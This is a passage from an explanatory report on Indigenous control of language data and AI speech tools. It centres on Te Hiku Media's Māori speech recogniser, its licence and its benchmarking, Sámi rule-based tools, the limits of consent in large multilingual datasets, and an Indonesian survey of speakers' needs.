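The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports these demands. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and oral traditions, along with their intellectual property over them. Article 13 gives them the right to revitalise their languages and pass them on. In *Primum Non Nocere*, Schwartz (2022) also draws on Article 18, which covers Indigenous decision-making institutions, to argue that researchers should answer to a community's governing bodies much as they answer to a funding agency. Researchers would build this relationship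 before the project starts, report regularly, and deliver something the community asked for.

None of this binds AI companies. The Declaration isn't a treaty and is addressed mainly to states. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four later endorsed it. No court or regulator enforces CARE either. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) explains that New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a treasure belonging to the Māori people, but the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

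Labels are one substitute for legal rights. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have attached "traditional knowledge" labels to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels explain how the community wants people to treat the recordings. Kukutai acknowledges that the labels are not legally enforceable but thinks they help institutions that want to behave well. The labels would do little to stop a program that collects audio automatically and ignores them.

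### How Te Hiku collected Māori speech

Five tribes of the far north collectively own Te Hiku, which has broadcast since 1990. It recorded interviews with elders who had grown up speaking Māori, partly so listeners could hear the region's language. In 2017 it began transcribing some of this archive for the public, but the work was very slow, so it decided to build software to help.

Te Hiku staff first explained the idea to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. They also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and learners, so Te Hiku held a competition in 2018. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, giving Te Hiku more than 300 hours of speech, an average of about seven minutes per person. Te Hiku attributes this success to the trust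 it had built with Māori communities, which a newly arrived company could not have bought.

The station considers itself the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of these recordings, with duties to the speakers and their relatives, rather than the owner. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors retain ownership. Azin and colleagues add that Te Hiku has turned down corporate offers to buy its recordings.

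### What the licence forbids

Other organisations can use Te Hiku's tools through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. An app might send a recording to Te Hiku and get back a transcript. The user never receives a copy of the model, so Te Hiku can cut off anyone who misuses it.

Users must sign a legally binding agreement before they get access to the service. Kukutai lists the forbidden uses, which include surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. Without the ban on collections, a competitor could feed thousands of hours of audio through the service and use the transcripts to train its own model. Whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and can choose whether to let Te Hiku learn from it.

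The agreement is much stronger than a label because Te Hiku can sue a user who breaks it. But it binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't apply to a company that trains on Māori videos from a public website. A breach may also be hard to detect, since a model doesn't come with a list of the recordings it was trained on.

The licence has spread beyond Te Hiku to a New Zealand government innovation lab, which uses it by default for Māori cultural content. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* says staff will embed the licence's wording in images, reports and videos so that people don't accidentally lose the conditions when they copy a file.

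### How accurate is Te Hiku's recogniser?

Te Hiku expanded its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 and switched to a better type of model. The word error rate on its own test fell from 27% to 10%. The model described in Duncan, Leoni and colleagues' *Fit for our purpose, not yours* has 120 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the larger versions of Whisper.

Error rates did not always determine which version Te Hiku released. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version that was better overall but less reliable with a northern pronunciation. In the far north, people often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions still wrote the standard spelling, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which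 makes no sense.

The language specialists refused to release it. The team suspected that an extra 930 hours of English had taught the model to associate the sound too strongly with the letter *h*. They added about 90 hours of Māori with regional variation and over 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. This solved the problem and reduced the overall error rate. A developer who looked only at the overall error rate would probably have released the faulty version.

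Te Hiku also rejects the usual test, FLEURS, which consists of recordings of people reading translated Wikipedia sentences. Duncan and colleagues assessed its Māori section as they would a student's work. They found beginners' grammar, misplaced accent marks, and poor pronunciation by two of the four speakers. The translator had described heavy traffic with *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. Te Hiku's own test uses real interviews and meetings with 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930.

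As Te Hiku's model got better at understanding the older speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable. That is plausible given the errors in FLEURS, but a model that had become too specialised would show the same result.

Comparisons with general models are therefore hard to interpret. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) repeats a claim from *Time* that Te Hiku's recogniser is 92% accurate and outperforms similar attempts by large technology companies. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* gives word error rates on FLEURS of 15.6% for the company's own product, 36.5% for a version of Whisper and 42.3% for one of Google's Gemini models. These rates are not comparable with Te Hiku's 10%, because the tests are completely different. All the general models in these comparisons are also old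 by the standards of late 2026.

To protect the community's control of its test, Te Hiku doesn't let outsiders download it, though it collaborates with others who work on Māori speech recognition. So Te Hiku, which has the strongest claim to accuracy in Māori, both wrote and marked the test. It could remove most of the doubt this creates without giving up any recordings, by letting Māori speakers from several tribes run current models on its own computers and publish only the scores.

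### Te Hiku in 2026

By May 2026, Te Hiku's recogniser had reached 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for mixed Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Papa Reo has state funding for seven years from 2020, so it may soon need new funding. It aims to give other small Indigenous communities a platform for building their own tools (The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*).

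Other Māori groups are now making tools too. Two researchers in Waikato, further south, created a synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of good recordings, although developers usually expect to need hundreds. They adapted an existing set of pronunciation rules so the program didn't have to learn everything from audio. The voice runs on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, and three tribes are to hold the model. One of the researchers told 1News (*What is real?*, 2025) that the project supports Te Hiku's work but lets each tribe provide its own voice.

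The wider dispute continues. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who compares today's AI companies to colonisers and thinks Māori data should stay in Māori hands.

### Sámi tools built on rules

The Sámi, an Indigenous people of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, have useful software that doesn't depend on large amounts of text. Researchers in Tromsø, Norway, have spent about two decades developing GiellaLT, a free system for making keyboards, spellcheckers and grammar checkers. People who know a language write down its words and the rules for how those words change form, and a program applies the rules.

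For example, the North Sámi word for "language" is *giella*, but "in the language" is *gielas*. The linguist enters the stem once and states which endings it can take. A separate rule shortens *ll* to *l* before some endings. The same rule turns *guolli* ("fish") into *guolis*, and the program can recognise either form even if nobody has published it.

Some forms are ambiguous. *Giela* can mean "of the language", or it can be the object of a verb. Another rule might pick the first reading before a word such as *birra* ("about"), which requires it. A grammar checker built like this can show why it marked a mistake, and a linguist can find and correct the rule behind a bad suggestion. Both are much harder with a neural model.

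Rules take years to write and can't produce anything like a chatbot, and a spellchecker enforces whichever standard its makers chose. But once the software exists, other communities can put their own words into it. For example, *itwêwina*, the Plains Cree dictionary, uses GiellaLT to recognise the many forms of Cree verbs.

The Tromsø researchers have also built a translator from North Sámi into Norwegian, but not from Norwegian into North Sámi. A Sámi speaker can write in Sámi and reach a Norwegian reader, and any translation mistakes appear in the Norwegian text. A translator into North Sámi could have added to the bad machine-written text that has troubled languages such as Greenlandic.

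Wiechetek and colleagues, who work on these tools, object to treating Indigenous texts as raw material for LLMs. *The Ethical Question* (2024) argues that text from the web often doesn't reflect the current written standard, and that some of it now comes from other language models. Developers who can't read the language won't notice errors in a model's input or output. The researchers add that such developers often disregard the copyright in the texts. They have an interest in the rival technology, but developers being unable to read their own data is a real problem, as FLEURS illustrates for Māori.

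Norway's government has nevertheless promised foundation models based on Norwegian and Sámi languages in its digital strategy for 2024 to 2030. Researchers at the University of Oslo and their partners have already taken a model from the French company Mistral and trained it further on Norwegian and North Sámi. A national model could reduce dependence on foreign companies, but the Sámi will still depend on others if the state decides which Sámi texts to use. Giving the three Sámi parliaments in the Nordic countries a formal role would partly meet the CARE requirement of authority to control.

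### Asking permission in a thousand languages

Projects that cover more than a thousand languages can't easily do what Te Hiku did. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching an agreement with each community takes three months. One team would need 400 years to cover 1,600 languages, and a hundred teams would need four years.

Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project of 2023 used existing recordings of the New Testament in more than 1,100 languages. Its paper reported that a Christian ethicist had advised that most Christians would not consider the text too sacred for machine learning. That advice doesn't establish whether the people who read the text aloud, or the communities whose languages they were speaking, agreed to the new use.

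Meta took more care in one respect with its later speech recogniser, Omnilingual ASR, because the native speakers it paid knew they were being recorded for a speech project. But the licence on these recordings lets anyone reuse them with credit. Speakers can agree to that for their own voices, but a community might reasonably say that no single speaker can agree to it for the language.

Large text collections are usually built without the writers' consent. FineWeb2, which covers over a thousand languages, comes from Common Crawl's web archive. A website's owner can ask Common Crawl not to collect its pages, but someone whose grandmother's story appears on another person's website can't.

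In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) agree that consent is more complicated than getting a signature. Many of them work for Google, and they warn that data collection could repeat past exploitation. They point out that some communities have their own ideas of who owns a language as a whole, and that companies may employ few people who speak the languages they model. Google and its competitors could act on these concerns without abandoning large projects, for example by dropping a language when a recognised body of its speakers objects. But the companies would have to decide which bodies to recognise, and many communities have no body that represents everyone.

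FLAIR (First Languages AI Reality), a smaller project on speech recognition for Indigenous languages of North America, uses more demanding agreements. RunningWolf (2024) describes terms under which the community keeps both the data and the intellectual property, and the project trains community members to collect recordings and develop tools themselves. This approach resembles Te Hiku's and is likely to be just as slow.

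### What do speakers want?

The largest recent survey of this question outside Europe found a lot of enthusiasm. Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, collected 861 responses in late 2024 and kept 811 after removing people who failed attention checks. The remaining respondents spoke 70 of Indonesia's more than 700 regional languages and lived in 35 of its 38 provinces.

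They rated how important six kinds of technology were for their language. For most of the tools, the researchers gave 3 points for "very important", 2 for "important", 1 for "not very important" and 0 for "not important". They then divided the total by the highest possible total:

importance score = total points / (3 × number of respondents)

A score of 1 would mean that everyone chose "very important". The table shows scores for all respondents, for those whose languages Al Kautsar and colleagues classed as threatened, and for those whose languages they classed as moribund, the most endangered group.

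| Technology | All (811) | Threatened (196) | Moribund (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Machine translation | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Grammar checking | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Text to speech | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Speech to text | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Digital assistants | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Speakers of threatened languages were more interested than average in every tool, while speakers of moribund languages cared much less about all of them except search. The moribund group had only 17 people, so one person changing an answer from "very important" to "not important" would move a score by 0.06, but the difference is large enough to deserve a proper study. People whose language has few speakers left may have little use for a grammar checker, or they may want teachers and recordings first.

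The machine translation score isn't fully comparable with the others because the survey asked about it differently. People who ticked at least three reasons for wanting it counted as finding it "very important". People most wanted translation from their regional language into Indonesian, the national language. The Tromsø team chose the same kind of direction for North Sámi.

In the same survey, 92.6% of respondents were excited about AI and 36.3% had concerns. Concern was more common among people who believed AI has privacy problems (45%) than among those who believed it has none (27%). The respondents were not typical Indonesians, however. Al Kautsar and colleagues sent an online form through their own professional networks, reaching teachers, journalists, university staff and local language ambassadors. More than four in five respondents had a university education, and nearly all used a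 computer or phone every day. People who dislike technology or have no internet connection would probably never have seen the form.

Surveys elsewhere have found different priorities. Al Kautsar and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,200 speakers of Basque, Breton, Karelian and Sardinian, who strongly wanted their languages to go digital. In a smaller study, researchers interviewed experts and 37 people in Creole-speaking communities and found that transcription was an important unmet need. The German dialect speakers who wanted machines to understand them cared more about assistants than about translation or spellcheckers.

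The clearest evidence of people declining the technology comes from talking to them in person, as Bird did in Arnhem Land (where his recorded tours remain private) and Roland Kuhn's team did in Canada. Researchers who want to know how many people would refuse should therefore visit and ask them, and offer "none of these" as an answer.

Almost none of these surveys include a question about who should hold the data. An Indonesian who wants a translation tool might be happy for Google to make it, or might want it only if a local university kept the recordings. A better questionnaire would offer a choice between a very good tool controlled by a foreign company and a slightly worse one controlled locally, and would vary the difference in quality.

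### What each option costs

Communities can combine several approaches, and most of them involve giving up some quality, money or control:

| Option | Cost to the community | Likely quality | Control | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Little money, but speakers may have to use poor outside tools | Depends on what outsiders find | Strong over private recordings, none over public text | Whoever holds the recordings |
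| Hold the data and build models | High | Good for the chosen tasks | Strong, through contracts | Trustees and language experts |
| Write rules | Years of expert work, little computing | Good for spelling and grammar, poor for conversation | Strong | Linguists and language bodies |
| Work with a large developer | Low | Potentially the best for general use | Depends on the contract | Whoever signs |
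| Publish data openly | Low | Depends on who uses it | Weak after release | Contributors, but only before release |

Refusing to share data works best for material that nobody has published. It is less effective for a language that is already online, because developers can train on the text they find there. If fluent speakers have withheld their best recordings, the resulting tools may be worse, and people who use a general chatbot in Māori will then read poor Māori, whether or not their elders approved of the chatbot.

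Building independent tools is expensive for a small language because much of the cost doesn't depend on the number of speakers. New Zealand's government awarded Papa Reo NZ$13 million, or about NZ$68 for each of the roughly 190,000 people who can hold a conversation in Māori. The same grant would be NZ$6,500 per speaker for a language with 2,000 speakers, such as Kunwinjku. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a typical cost, because Papa Reo is meant to serve several languages and the Waikato voice shows that some tools need far less money. Small neural models trained on a single language are another cheap option if the community only needs something like predictive typing.

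A partnership with a large developer spares the community most of this expense and gives speakers a tool that can do far more than transcribe. But the community has most of its bargaining power before it hands over the data. It can later ask for the files to be deleted, as the Algonquian Dictionaries Project did, but removing what a model has learned from them usually means retraining it. The governments of Iceland and Wales could negotiate with OpenAI on behalf of a recognised official language, while an Indigenous community of a few thousand people would need a lawyer even to understand the contract.

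An agreement announced in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) is a useful model for a partnership, although it doesn't involve a large AI company. RNZ, the public radio broadcaster, set conditions for using its archive recordings to develop Māori tools. Nobody may profit from access to the recordings, only material that has already been broadcast without restrictions is included, and any new use needs a fresh agreement. The partners will also check whether the tools have improved on dialects and on names that people no longer use. A community could make similar demands of technology companies, though a ban on profit would put many of them off.

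Local control does not end disagreements within a community. When Te Hiku improved its recogniser for native speakers born before 1930, progress slowed slightly for younger first-language speakers and for people who mix Māori with English. Te Hiku accepted this because its main aim is to restore the sound of the older speakers. Yet Duncan and colleagues expect younger speakers and learners to be the technology's most likely users. Only 16% of the five tribes' members live in the far north, so many of the people affected by such decisions rarely meet those who make them.
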